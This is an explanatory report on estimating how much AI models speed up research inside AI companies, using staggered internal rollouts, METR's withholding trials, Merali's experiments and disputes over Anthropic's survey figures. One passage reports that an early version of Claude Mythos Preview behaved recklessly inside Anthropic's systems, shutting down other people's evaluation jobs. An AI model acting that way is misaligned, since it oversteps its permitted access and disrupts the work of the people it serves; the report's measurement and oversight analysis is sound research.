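# Using the staggered internal rollout of new AI models to measure research speed

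## Research speed, full withholding and staggered access

Companies that develop AI models also use them in their own research to write code, set up experiments and analyse the results. How much this speeds up research matters outside the companies too, because if each model speeds up the building of the next, AI could improve faster than anyone can check it for danger.

The most direct way to measure AI's effect on research speed is an experiment in which some researchers work without AI, but researchers have become reluctant to do that. Another way is to compare teams during a staggered rollout, since developers often give some of their own teams a new model before others. While the other teams still use an older model, comparing how the two groups' output changes gives an estimate of what the new model contributes.

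### The counterfactual and random assignment

Suppose a team finishes 30 experiments in its first month with a new model. The model's effect is the difference between 30 and the number the team would have finished that month without it. Nobody can observe that second number, which statisticians call the counterfactual, so an evaluator has to estimate it from observed data.

A team's own past is an obvious but poor baseline for measuring how much a new model speeds up its research. Since last quarter, the company may have hired people or bought more chips for experiments, and the team may have moved on to an easier problem. Comparing the team with another that worked in the same month without the model accounts for some of these changes. But if managers gave the model first to their most able or enthusiastic people, those people would probably have done more even without it.

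With random assignment, a coin toss or its computer equivalent decides who gets the model, instead of managers. The result doesn't depend on skill, enthusiasm or the difficulty of the work, so the two groups differ in these respects only by chance, and chance differences shrink as the groups grow. The average output of the group without the model is then a fair estimate of what the other group would have produced without it.

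### Uplift for a team, acceleration for a developer

Uplift is a researcher's or team's output with a given AI model divided by their output under an alternative. A team that finishes 30 experiments with a model and would have finished 20 without it has an uplift of 1.5. The alternative has to be stated because it may be no AI (total uplift) or the model the new one replaces (incremental uplift).

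A developer's acceleration is the factor by which its AI progress is faster than it would otherwise be. It can be far smaller than the uplift of its staff. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, staff at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, estimated that its most capable internal model sped them up by a factor of about 12 on average. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares that figure with an outside estimate that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

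The two numbers are less at odds than they look. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasons:

1. A model's capabilities depend on the computing power that goes into training it and on "compute multipliers", the improvements in algorithms and architecture that get more out of the same computing power. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, the multipliers have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra puts the necessary factor at perhaps 2.5 to 3, and uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
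2. Finding a multiplier takes labour and also computing power for experiments. In a simple Cobb-Douglas model, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs, progress is P = L^0.5 × C^0.5, where L is research labour and C is compute for experiments. With C held fixed, P grows only as the square root of L. To make P two to three times as large, L has to become four to nine times as large.
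3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed to hold the new pace keeps rising. Cotra's guess for the uplift that researchers would need by late 2026 is about 10.

Cotra calls this last figure very uncertain, and the result depends on the exponents. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, so an uplift of about 3.5 is enough to double P. Under any such formula, though, even an accurate uplift for a team is not enough to calculate the developer's acceleration.

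Counts of output raise a similar problem. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) points out that this does not amount to eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. Kwa still derives an uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone, using standard economic assumptions and supposing that a line of code is worth as much as before. The estimate is Kwa's own, and some colleagues disagree with it.

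### Full withholding, and METR's trial of 2025

Full withholding is a trial in which some researchers, chosen at random, work without any AI tools. It is the benchmark for measuring AI's effect on research speed because it shows what researchers would produce without AI with the fewest assumptions. Since assignment is random and the comparison group has no AI, the ratio of the two groups' output is the total uplift.

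The best-known experiment of this type comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) withheld AI from some tasks rather than from some people, so each participant worked both with and without it. They recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and had an average of five years' experience on their project. The programmers listed real tasks that needed doing, such as bug reports and feature requests, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether generative AI was allowed for each of the 246 tasks. When it was, programmers could use any AI tools they liked, or none; most used the code editor Cursor Pro with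 Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour, and they recorded their screens and reported their own working time.

The programmers defined the tasks before the coin toss, which matters more than it may seem. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or completed pull requests (packages of changes that a programmer submits for review). AI can inflate both without anyone getting more done, because it may write wordier code and programmers may split one job into several. With the task fixed in advance, Becker and colleagues could compare the time it took:

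S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

A negative S means AI saved time. Before the trial, the programmers expected an S of −24 percent, while economics experts predicted −39 percent and machine learning experts −38 percent. The measured S was +19 percent, meaning tasks took longer when programmers could use AI. This is an uplift of 1 ÷ 1.19, or about 0.84. After the trial, the programmers still believed AI had cut their time by 20 percent.

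The slowdown result is now dated, since it comes from models from the first half of 2025. It also covers only a handful of people who knew their code extremely well, in projects that averaged 1.1 million lines and had strict standards for new contributions. Only 44 percent of the participants had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warned at the time against extending the result to other settings or later models. The finding that participants misjudged their own speed has held up better. Just after doing the work, they were wrong about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down, which is a reason for caution with any figure based on how much faster researchers say they feel.

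### Why the experiment stopped working

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 and reported in February 2026 that its results had become unreliable. The design was much the same but on a larger scale, with 57 programmers, including 10 from the first experiment, and more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories. Pay was lower, at $50 an hour.

| Group | Change in task time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
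|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning programmers, later trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New recruits, later trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The two later estimates point towards a speed-up, but both intervals include zero. METR put little weight on either estimate because some programmers and tasks were missing from the study. More programmers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did join, 30 to 50 percent told METR that they held back some tasks for fear that they would be randomly assigned to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

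For example, suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI makes no difference to five of them and cuts the other five to one hour each, so it reduces the total work from 100 hours to 55. If the programmer submits only the five tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the experiment will show no effect. Random assignment can't correct this, because it balances only the tasks that enter the trial. METR concluded that its estimates probably understated the speed-up, and that the problem would get worse as the models improved.

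Some participants were also less likely to finish tasks on which they could not use AI, and one finished none of them. Others found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an AI agent (a model that carries out a job over many steps on its own) was running. The lower pay probably also discouraged people from taking part, so reluctance to give up AI is not the whole explanation.

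METR listed six other approaches: shorter and more intensive experiments, perhaps at higher pay; observational data on how programmers use AI; better questionnaires; experiments with tasks set by the experimenters; tests of what AI agents can do alone; and randomising people instead of tasks. The last is full withholding in the strict sense. It would stop participants from choosing tasks with the random assignment in mind, but METR expected it to drive away even more of the people who rely on AI, and to need more data for the same precision. The list does not include comparing people who get a new model on different dates.

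Withholding AI from researchers is harder inside a leading AI company than among open-source volunteers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the companies' own figures. Claude writes more than 90 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time in August 2026. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. If a random half of the researchers had to work without AI for a month, the company would lose a great deal of work in a competitive market. It is also unclear what the trial would measure, since researchers without AI would still spend the month reading and extending code that Claude had written, alongside colleagues who still had their agents.

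### What is known in late 2026

Without such trials, evaluators have relied on surveys, records and interviews. In a survey from May 2026, METR (2026) asked people how AI had changed their work. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times for the value of their work, and the median for speed was 3 times. METR gave tentative reasons to think the answers were too high. The same month, in a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's staff survey offered little evidence about overall risk. The reviewers criticised the survey's sample size and question framing, and cited METR's earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

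In August, Anthropic wrote in its *Risk Report* (2026) that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. A factor of 2 matters because the company's safety policy treats it as an early warning. As Cotra summarises the policy, the company crosses the threshold when its capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, provided that the increase is plausibly due to AI. According to Brinsa, the unpublished version of the report was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low, but said it might plausibly have passed 2 already. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models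 had already crossed the threshold.

The most thorough outside estimate is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

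Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably getting better at well-specified tasks at about double the pace of the period between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite benchmark score. Since October 2025, it had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included.

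All of these figures compare Anthropic with its own past, so they would be the same whether the cause was AI, new staff or more chips. Calculating acceleration in the sense defined above also requires knowing how fast Anthropic would have been moving in October 2026 without AI's help, and METR offered a judgement about this. It ruled out faster growth in training compute with some confidence, thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the increase.

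METR based the 80 percent figure on records and interviews, without an experiment, and called it subjective and substantially uncertain. It found no consensus among Anthropic's staff. One researcher said that people now try many ideas they would once have skipped, because each used to take a day or two to implement. Another said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Readers cannot retrace METR's reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and, METR states, redacted most of the evidence that METR's staff had found most informative. By Cotra's account, the redactions included the reasons for attributing the speed-up to AI.

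The estimated acceleration due to AI depends heavily on how much of the rise in pace is attributed to it. If the old pace was 1, the new pace is 2, and AI accounts for 80 percent of the rise, the pace without AI would have been 1.2, and the acceleration due to AI is 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. Tadepalli disputes the 80 percent figure. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, separate from the compute used to train the final models. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for this growth brings AI's share below half. At exactly half, the acceleration would be 2 ÷ 1.5, or about 1.3. (Both calculations leave out any help AI was already giving before October 2025, which would push the true figure up.) Everyone accepts the same overall pace, so the disagreement is over attribution, and more benchmark scores would not settle it.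 Comparing people who have a given model with people who do not would at least provide direct evidence.

### Staggered access in one example

Such comparisons may already exist inside the companies in the form of staggered access, where different teams get a new model on different dates. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes a case from 2026 in which Anthropic, as a precaution, first deployed an internal model known only as Model 2 in a limited way, in places with better controls. In its November assessment, METR used internal access dates for models that Anthropic never released, treating the day most employees got access as the equivalent of a release date. This places a model on a timeline but does not compare the teams that had it with the teams that did not.

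Suppose a developer has two research teams that both use its current model. In February each team completes 20 experiments. On 1 March the developer gives the first team a new model, but for security reasons makes the second team wait until May. In March the first team completes 30 experiments and the second completes 24.

The early team went from 20 experiments in February to 30 in March, a speedup of 1.5 times. But the waiting team also improved, from 20 to 24, without the new model. Something else must have helped it, perhaps a faster computing cluster, and that presumably helped the early team too. So 24 is a better estimate than 20 of what the early team would have done in March without the new model, and the uplift is 30 ÷ 24, or 1.25. The same reasoning can be applied by subtraction, which economists call difference-in-differences. Subtracting the waiting team's gain of 4 from the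 early team's gain of 10 gives an estimated 6 extra experiments a month from the new model.

Everyone in this example kept using AI, so the objection to working without it, which drove participants away from METR's second trial, does not arise. The figure of 1.25 is therefore an uplift over the previous model, not over working without AI. The developer chose which team went first instead of randomizing, so the figure depends on the assumption that the early team would also have reached 24 without early access.

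## Whether to compare the newest model with no AI or with its predecessor

An uplift of 1.25 over the previous model, like the early team's in the example above, could come from a laboratory where AI contributes little or from one where AI already does most of the research. To find out how much AI speeds up research in total, an evaluator has to compare the new model with no AI, and a staggered rollout doesn't provide that comparison directly.

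### Total and incremental uplift

Number the models in the order a team adopts them, so that Y(1) is the team's output with its first AI model, Y(k) its output with model k, and Y(0) its output with no AI at all. Total uplift is then

U(k) = Y(k) ÷ Y(0)

and incremental uplift is

m(k) = Y(k) ÷ Y(k−1).

If the early team would have finished 10 experiments in March with no AI, 24 with the old model and 30 with the new one, its total uplift is 3 (30/10) and its incremental uplift is 1.25 (30/24). The rollout provides evidence about the 24 and the 30 but not the 10, because the waiting teams keep using the old model.

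Other experiments on AI and productivity have a version of this problem. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 researchers who run such experiments. Some of their comparison groups had only basic internet search, while others had help from human experts or other software. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had Copilot, an AI coding assistant, so a measured effect is "always relative to something". The interviewees wanted researchers to state what a new tool displaces. In a staggered rollout, that is the previous model and everything people have built around it.

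An incremental uplift near 1 is easy to misread as a sign that AI has little effect. Suppose the old model tripled a team's output and the new one adds another 2 percent. Then the incremental uplift m(k) is 1.02, which few studies could distinguish from no effect, but the uplift over no AI, U(k), is 3.06.

Incremental uplift can also fall below 1, since newer models are not always better. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents learn from experience, compares three successive versions of Google's Gemini Flash on the same tasks with the same tools. Version 3.6 completed 21.0 percent of the levels, version 3.7 completed 25.3 percent, and version 3.8 completed 21.2 percent. Version 3.8 also used far more text than 3.7, and it still did worse than 3.7 when the models could use feedback to revise their work.

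Release order can also mislead because a newer model may be less capable than an earlier one. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 after it had assessed Claude Mythos Preview, and judged Opus 4.8 the less capable of the two. Comparing models in order of release would therefore include a switch to a weaker model that researchers with access to Mythos Preview had little reason to make. For a rollout study, the predecessor has to be the model the waiting teams actually use.

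### Multiplying the links

If an evaluator has measured the incremental uplift of every model since the first, total uplift is the product:

U(k) = m(1) × m(2) × … × m(k)

Chaining multiplies the links Y(1) ÷ Y(0), Y(2) ÷ Y(1) and so on, up to Y(k) ÷ Y(k−1). The intermediate outputs each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel and leave Y(k) ÷ Y(0). Links of 1.2, 1.25 and 1.3 give a total uplift of 1.95.

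The cancellation is exact on paper, but real measurements come from different dates. Write U₂(1) for the total uplift that model 1 would give at the time of the second rollout. Three successive rollouts then measure

U₁(1) × [U₂(2) ÷ U₂(1)] × [U₃(3) ÷ U₃(2)]

The evaluator wants U₃(3), and gets it if U₂(1) = U₁(1) and U₃(2) = U₂(2), meaning that each model is worth as much, compared with no AI, when its successor arrives as it was when new.

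The chain also has to start from a measured link to no AI. Without m(1), the product of the remaining links gives only the newest model's uplift over the first model. A developer that didn't run a trial without AI early on can't do so now. It could borrow another study's figure, such as the uplift of 0.84 from METR's trial of early 2025, but that figure is for open-source programmers rather than AI researchers.

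The terms don't cancel if one link comes from a different group of people, because Y(1) for programmers is a different quantity from Y(1) for research scientists. They also don't cancel if the tasks change. If researchers respond to a new model by taking on problems they would once have skipped, the next comparison will use those problems, and its Y(k−1) will no longer be the output that the previous link measured.

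Learning is harder to deal with. In the first month of a rollout, the early team is new to its model, while the waiting team may have had a year of practice with the old one. Suppose people get 10 percent more out of any model after a year's practice with it. The second and third links would then each be too low by a factor of 1.1, and the product would be 17 percent too low even as an estimate of the third model's effect in its first month. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected that a complete novice would get little from AI at first but do much better after six months. An evaluator can let the early team practise before measuring, but by then the waiting team may have the new model too.

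The old model's value can change in other ways while it is in service:

- Better tools can raise it. Suppose model 1 gave an uplift of 1.2 when it was new and gives 1.4 by the time of the second rollout, thanks to better software around it. If model 2 is then 1.25 times as good, its total uplift is 1.4 × 1.25 = 1.75. The chain gives 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5.
- Lost skills can raise it too. If researchers forget how to do work they now delegate, Y(0) falls and every model's uplift over no AI goes up, though no model has improved. In a study of its own engineers and researchers, Anthropic raised the question of how they would maintain their technical expertise.
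- Reorganised work can lower it. Once a company has arranged its code and procedures around the new model, the old one may cope badly with them. The waiting teams' output then drops, and the link overstates how far the new model improves on what the old one used to do.

Developers also change a model without changing its name. One interviewee in the study by Paskov and colleagues noticed that a model had started to refuse more requests and that the earlier version was no longer available. For a chain of comparisons, the evaluator needs a fixed version of each model, or at least a record of when it changed.

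Even if all of this holds, errors accumulate. Multiplying the links means adding their logarithms, and if the errors are independent, their variances add. If each of the three links above has a standard error of 0.1 in logs, the standard error of the chain is √3 × 0.1, or about 0.17, and the 95 percent interval around 1.95 runs from about 1.4 to 2.7. With six such links, the interval would run from the estimate divided by 1.6 to the estimate multiplied by 1.6.

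More data narrows that interval but does not reduce bias. If each link is 5 percent too high, perhaps because the company always gives new models to its most enthusiastic team first, the product of six links is 34 percent too high (1.05⁶ ≈ 1.34). A 5 percent bias would be hard to notice in any one rollout because it is only half a standard error.

### Experiments with models of different capability

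An evaluator can avoid many of these problems by randomly assigning people to older models, newer models or no AI over the same period. People then use the old and new models on the same tasks, and the evaluator doesn't need a chain of comparisons. Ali Merali, an economist at Yale University, has run two experiments of this kind.

Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave 300 professional translators either one of 13 language models or no AI. Each translated one text unaided, as a test of skill, then five more under the assigned condition. Good translations earned a bonus. Access to a model cut the average time per text from 601 to 414 seconds, a total uplift of about 1.45.

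With 13 models and a comparison group, each model had only about 20 translators, too few to compare one model with the next. Merali instead fitted a line relating task time to the computing power used to train each model. Among people who had AI, time fell by 12.3 percent for every tenfold increase in training compute, though a regression in the paper's appendix that uses the logarithm of time gives about 9 percent. Translation quality also improved. Merali converts the 12.3 percent figure into a "GPT-jump", the roughly 70-fold difference in training compute between successively numbered GPT models, and gets 22.7 percent less time, or an incremental uplift of about 1.3 per generation. The models covered just over a hundredfold range of compute, so the experiment spans little more than one such generation.

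The effect per generation depended heavily on how fast the translator worked without AI. A GPT-jump cut time by 9 percent, an incremental uplift of 1.1, for people who had finished the unaided text faster than the median, and by 39 percent, an uplift of 1.64, for the slower half. Over three generations, those uplifts would multiply to 1.3 for the fast translators and 4.4 for the slow ones, so a chain that mixes links from both groups could give almost any value in between. If the pattern carries over to AI companies, a link measured on junior staff would be a poor guide to the uplift for senior staff.

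Merali estimates from the fitted line that a model trained with about 10²³ computing operations would deliver 55 percent of the gains of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the largest model in the experiment, which was trained with about a hundred times as many. An evaluator who measured only improvements on the smaller model would therefore miss more than half of the larger model's gain over working without AI.

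In a second experiment, reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (the two papers share a main title), Merali (2025) recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. They did tasks such as revising a financial report or analysing a product test, which took 26 minutes on average. Each participant again had either one of 13 models, from Llama-2 to GPT-5, or none. Merali found that each year of progress in the models cut task time by about 8 percent, an incremental uplift of roughly 1.09 a year. The 95 percent interval implied by the published standard error is wide, from about half a percent to 15 percent.

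Part of the 8 percent may come from the step from no AI to some AI, rather than from newer models improving on older ones. Merali measured each model's release date in months since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and entered the people without AI at month zero. Suppose tasks take 25 minutes without AI and 22 minutes with any model, whether it came out in month 10, 20 or 30. A line fitted to these four points falls by about 1.1 minutes a year even though the models are equally good, because the slower group without AI is at month zero.

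Merali's regressions on training compute exclude the group without AI. In them, a tenfold increase in compute is associated with about 6 percent less time, with a 95 percent interval from 16 percent less to 6 percent more, which is consistent with both useful gains per generation and none. Grades on analytical and writing tasks rise with the model's release date in a regression that includes people without AI, but are flat against training compute in one that excludes them. This comparison is imperfect because the two regressions also measure progress on different scales. The results do not support a firm estimate of m(k).

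| Experiment | Task time with AI, compared with no AI | Task time with newer or larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Translators, 2024 | −31% | −12.3% per tenfold compute, AI users only |
| Consultants, analysts and managers, 2025 | −6%, not significant | −8% a year, including people without AI |
| The same, AI users only | n/a | −6% per tenfold compute, not significant |

The total uplift in the 2025 experiment is also uncertain. Merali reports that AI raised base earnings per minute by 81 percent after adjustment for profession and task. Without that adjustment, the rise is 50 percent. Average task time fell only from 1,600 to 1,499 seconds, an uplift of 1.07. Base pay per task was fixed, so earnings per minute depend only on speed, but a few very fast finishers raise average earnings per minute much more than they lower average task time.

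Merali then projects productivity five years ahead as 1.813 ÷ 0.92⁵ = 2.75. The 1.813 measures earnings per minute, while the five factors of 0.92 measure task time. Starting from the change in average task time would give about 1.6. The yearly factors may also double-count part of the 1.813, because the 8 percent estimate is partly based on the group without AI.

Testing the models alone would be much cheaper than studying people who use them, and it would easily show progress between generations, but it would not measure uplift, because no one would be using the models to get work done. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) put the same 615 questions to four OpenAI models released over about two years. The average score rose from 63.9 percent for GPT-4 Turbo, the oldest, to 87.2 percent for GPT-5.4, the newest. Under a stricter rule that gave credit only for complete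 answers, it rose from 13.2 to 47.6 percent. The newest model's score was 1.4 times the oldest's under the first rule and 3.6 times under the second, and neither ratio is an uplift.

In Merali's 2025 experiment, when models did the analytical and writing tasks alone, expert graders scored them about half a point higher, on a seven-point scale, for every tenfold increase in compute, and the best scored above 6. But people working with the models averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had, improving the weaker models' drafts and making the stronger models' drafts worse. At least in this setting, a developer that inferred m(k) from benchmark scores would have predicted large gains in quality that its staff did not achieve.

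Much of this may not apply to AI research in late 2026. *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, Merali's summary of the 2025 experiment, lists the main limits: the tasks took about half an hour, the participants came from an online recruitment platform, and they used the models in an ordinary chat window, without tools or the ability to run code. Researchers at AI companies now hand long jobs to agents, so their gains from a better model could be much larger. Merali's registration of the study also listed software engineers, the profession closest to these researchers, but the published results cover only consultants, analysts and managers.

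Merali is setting up a standing panel of professionals to do standardised tasks whenever a developer releases a major model, and also plans experiments on machine-learning research tasks that take several days. Chaining requires links from similar people and tasks at every release, which the panel could supply.

### What Anthropic's factor of 4 referred to

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a survey about Claude Mythos Preview in the model's system card, the document a developer publishes about its tests of a model. Technical staff estimated how much the model raised their productivity "relative to zero AI assistance". Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4. (The geometric mean suits ratios: the geometric mean of 2 and 8 is 4.)

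With that wording, 4 is an estimate of total uplift. It includes everything AI had already been doing for the staff before Mythos Preview arrived. If the same people would have answered 3 for the model they used before, the incremental uplift of Mythos Preview is 1.33, and if they would have answered 3.8, it is 1.05. A staggered rollout at the time might have found either of these, and neither would have contradicted the survey. (Both would still rest on staff's impressions of their own speed, which METR's first trial found to be unreliable.)

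Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that the number is hard to interpret even with the baseline stated. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, sets out several questions that staff might have had in mind:

1. If everyone at the company worked X times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, but had no AI, what X would leave the company as productive as it is now?
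2. If the company had X times as many people with the same skills but no AI, what X would do so?
3. If the company had done last week's work without AI, how many times as long would it have taken?
4. What share of the work does AI do?

The first three questions all compare AI with no AI, but they can have very different answers. Redwood argues that making everyone four times as fast is worth much more than hiring four times as many people. Measuring uplift on last week's work is also misleading, because people take on low-value tasks when AI makes them quick. For example, a researcher might spend a week with AI on one important analysis and a stack of optional charts. All of it would have taken four weeks by hand, but without AI the researcher would have skipped most of the charts and finished the analysis in a week and a half. The uplift is 4 if the evaluator holds the tasks fixed and 1.5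 if the evaluator counts only what mattered. In its May 2026 survey, METR asked separately about speed and about value, which it defined as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". This effect is one reason the two sets of answers differed.

Redwood guessed, with low confidence, that the answer to the first question was about 1.55. It thought well-informed Anthropic staff who had considered the matter would also give answers closer to 1.5 than to 4. If the true answer were 4, Redwood would have cut its forecast of the time until AI can automate coding from about four years to 1.3 years. Anthropic later published more about the survey in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7.

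The two also disagreed about how much an uplift of 4 would speed up the company's overall progress. Redwood uses the Cobb-Douglas formula with the same exponents as Tadepalli, so an uplift of 4 makes research progress 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. It attributes two-thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. On these assumptions, reaching the factor of 2 in Anthropic's safety policy would take an uplift of about 5.3. Redwood says the required uplift would be about 8 under a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Anthropic wrote that the uplift would have to be roughly ten times what it had observed, which implies about 40.

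Part of this gap may come from what staff meant by the original number. If they answered 4 based on a general impression, and the answer to Redwood's first question was nearer 1.5, then a survey result of 40 might correspond to a much smaller real uplift. Redwood allows for that reading. If the number is taken literally, though, Anthropic's requirement is several times too high, and the company could pass the threshold long before its survey showed it.

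The capabilities of Anthropic's models had been rising faster in the period before Mythos Preview. In the system card, one of Anthropic's reasons for not treating this as evidence of a large uplift from the new model was that any help from AI would have come from earlier models. Redwood Research called this backwards, and the definitions support that criticism. Since U(k) = U(k−1) × m(k), evidence that the old model gave a large uplift raises the estimate for the new one, unless the new model is worse. Anthropic's more direct evidence was that the people behind the gains it could identify said they had made them without significant help from AI. If they are right, U(k−1) was modest, and the faster rise is no reason to think otherwise.

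### Choosing the comparison

Comparing each model with its predecessor shows whether each generation speeds up research by more than the last. Suppose m(k), the factor by which model k multiplies output relative to its predecessor, is 1.2, 1.25 and 1.3 for three successive models. Each model then multiplies output by more than the one before, and research may be feeding back into faster research. The totals relative to no AI would be 1.2, 1.5 and 1.95. An evaluator could calculate m(k) from these by dividing one uncertain total by another, but a staggered rollout measures it directly.

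Developers already compare each model with its predecessor, though mostly using benchmark scores. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic argued that progress was not speeding up further, because the model was above the long-run trend by about as much as Mythos Preview had been. It also referred to internal measures of how much AI was accelerating its research, but did not publish them. Anthropic ran no new staff survey for Opus 4.8, and said in the system card that it expected to rely more on direct measurements of researcher uplift in future. Measuring the incremental uplift from staggered access would be one way to do this.

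To compare links fairly, an evaluator has to allow for the time between models. A link of 1.15 after six months is a faster pace than a link of 1.3 after a year, because two successive links of 1.15 multiply to 1.32. Rising links are also hard to detect. The difference between 1.2 and 1.3 is 0.08 in logs. If each link has a standard error of 0.1, the standard error of the difference is 0.14, which is larger than the difference itself. For a difference of that size to be statistically significant, each link would need a standard error of about 0.03, which would require roughly twelve times as much data.

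An evaluator who compares each model only with its predecessor can miss a large cumulative change. An interviewee quoted by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem, because the reference point moves up a little each time and no single comparison looks alarming. For example, an incremental uplift of 1.1 with a standard error of 0.1 would not be statistically significant, so an evaluator might report eight of them in a row as inconclusive, even though their product is 2.1. If the errors are independent, the 95 percent interval for that product is about 1.2 to 3.7, so the eight results together are good evidence of an effect that none of them could establish alone.

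An evaluator needs total uplift to apply any threshold like "twice as fast as without AI". The figures in the Mythos Preview dispute (5.3, 8 and 40) are all multiples of output without AI, so an incremental uplift of 1.25 can't be compared with them directly. The evaluator could multiply it by the old model's total uplift to get the new model's, but only with a trustworthy value for the old model. Staggered access doesn't provide that value, and neither does a long series of rollouts that began after everyone already had AI.

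Few people would agree to have AI fully withheld, and the comparison would still be ambiguous, because "without AI" can mean either losing AI now or never having had it. Suppose a team finishes 30 experiments a month with the newest model. If the company took AI away tomorrow, the team might finish 10, because its members are out of practice and may know their own code mainly through AI. Learning about the codebase is one of the most common uses of Claude among Anthropic's engineers and researchers. A team at a similar company that had never used AI might finish 15, because the company would have kept those skills, written code its staff could follow, and perhaps hired more people.

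A perfectly run trial with the first team would find a total uplift of 3, which is the right figure for a company that wants to know what it would lose in an outage. The uplift is 2 compared with the company that never had AI, and this is closer to what people usually mean when they ask how much AI has sped up research. No experiment on the present staff could measure that company's figure of 15, even if everyone agreed to give up their tools.

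## Establishing which teams had the model, and when

In the two-team example, everyone on the first team got the new model on 1 March, and the second team didn't use it until May. In real rollouts, though, some people on an early team never open the new model, someone on a waiting team borrows a colleague's access, and the developer replaces the model with a better version halfway through. An evaluator who doesn't know about this will compare two groups that differ less than they seem to, and will usually underestimate the model's effect.

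### A record for each team and week

The evaluator needs one entry for each team in each week. For two invented teams of ten people, the record might look like this:

| Team and week | Allowed? | People using it | Share of team's AI work | Version | Tools and limits | Who decided, and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, 2–6 March | Yes | 5 of 10 | 20% | Snapshot 1 | Chat only | Security lead; team works on a secure cluster |
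| Early, 9–13 March | Yes | 8 of 10 | 60% | Snapshot 2 | Coding agent, daily cap | As above |
| Waiting, 2–6 March | No | 0 of 10 | 0% | None | None | Security lead; cluster not yet approved |
| Waiting, 9–13 March | No | 2 of 10 | 5% | Snapshot 2 | Through a colleague's account | Nobody approved it |

The share of work is needed because counting users would give the same weight to someone who tried the model once as to someone who used it for all their work. A lot of the use also runs unattended. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described staff using Claude Opus 4.6 for research, model training and security, both with and without human operators. The evaluator has to credit unattended runs to the team that started them.

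The version matters because developers start using a model before they have finished training it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview says staff got the "first early version" on 24 February 2026. The company then changed the training several times after the model behaved recklessly inside its systems, for example by shutting down other people's evaluation jobs. A study of those weeks would measure an average over several versions, some of which were more troublesome to work with than the final one.

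A model's tools can matter as much as its version. On one test in the same system card, which asks a model to make low-level code run faster, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with the standard scaffold (the software that lets a model run code and use tools) and a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental one. If an early team gets a new model and a new scaffold in the same week, its extra output comes from both. Settings can also be wrong without anyone noticing. Anthropic found a bug in its evaluations that had limited models to 200,000 tokens of text at a time, even when they could handle a million.

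Waiting teams need entries that are just as complete, including any models they use from other companies. If a rival releases a better coding model in April and a waiting team switches to it, the comparison from then on is between the company's new model and the rival's, so it no longer estimates the uplift over the new model's predecessor.

People also change teams, and a keen researcher may move to an early team to get the model. The evaluator can therefore count everyone under the team they belonged to before the rollout was announced, and treat the move as another way of getting access.

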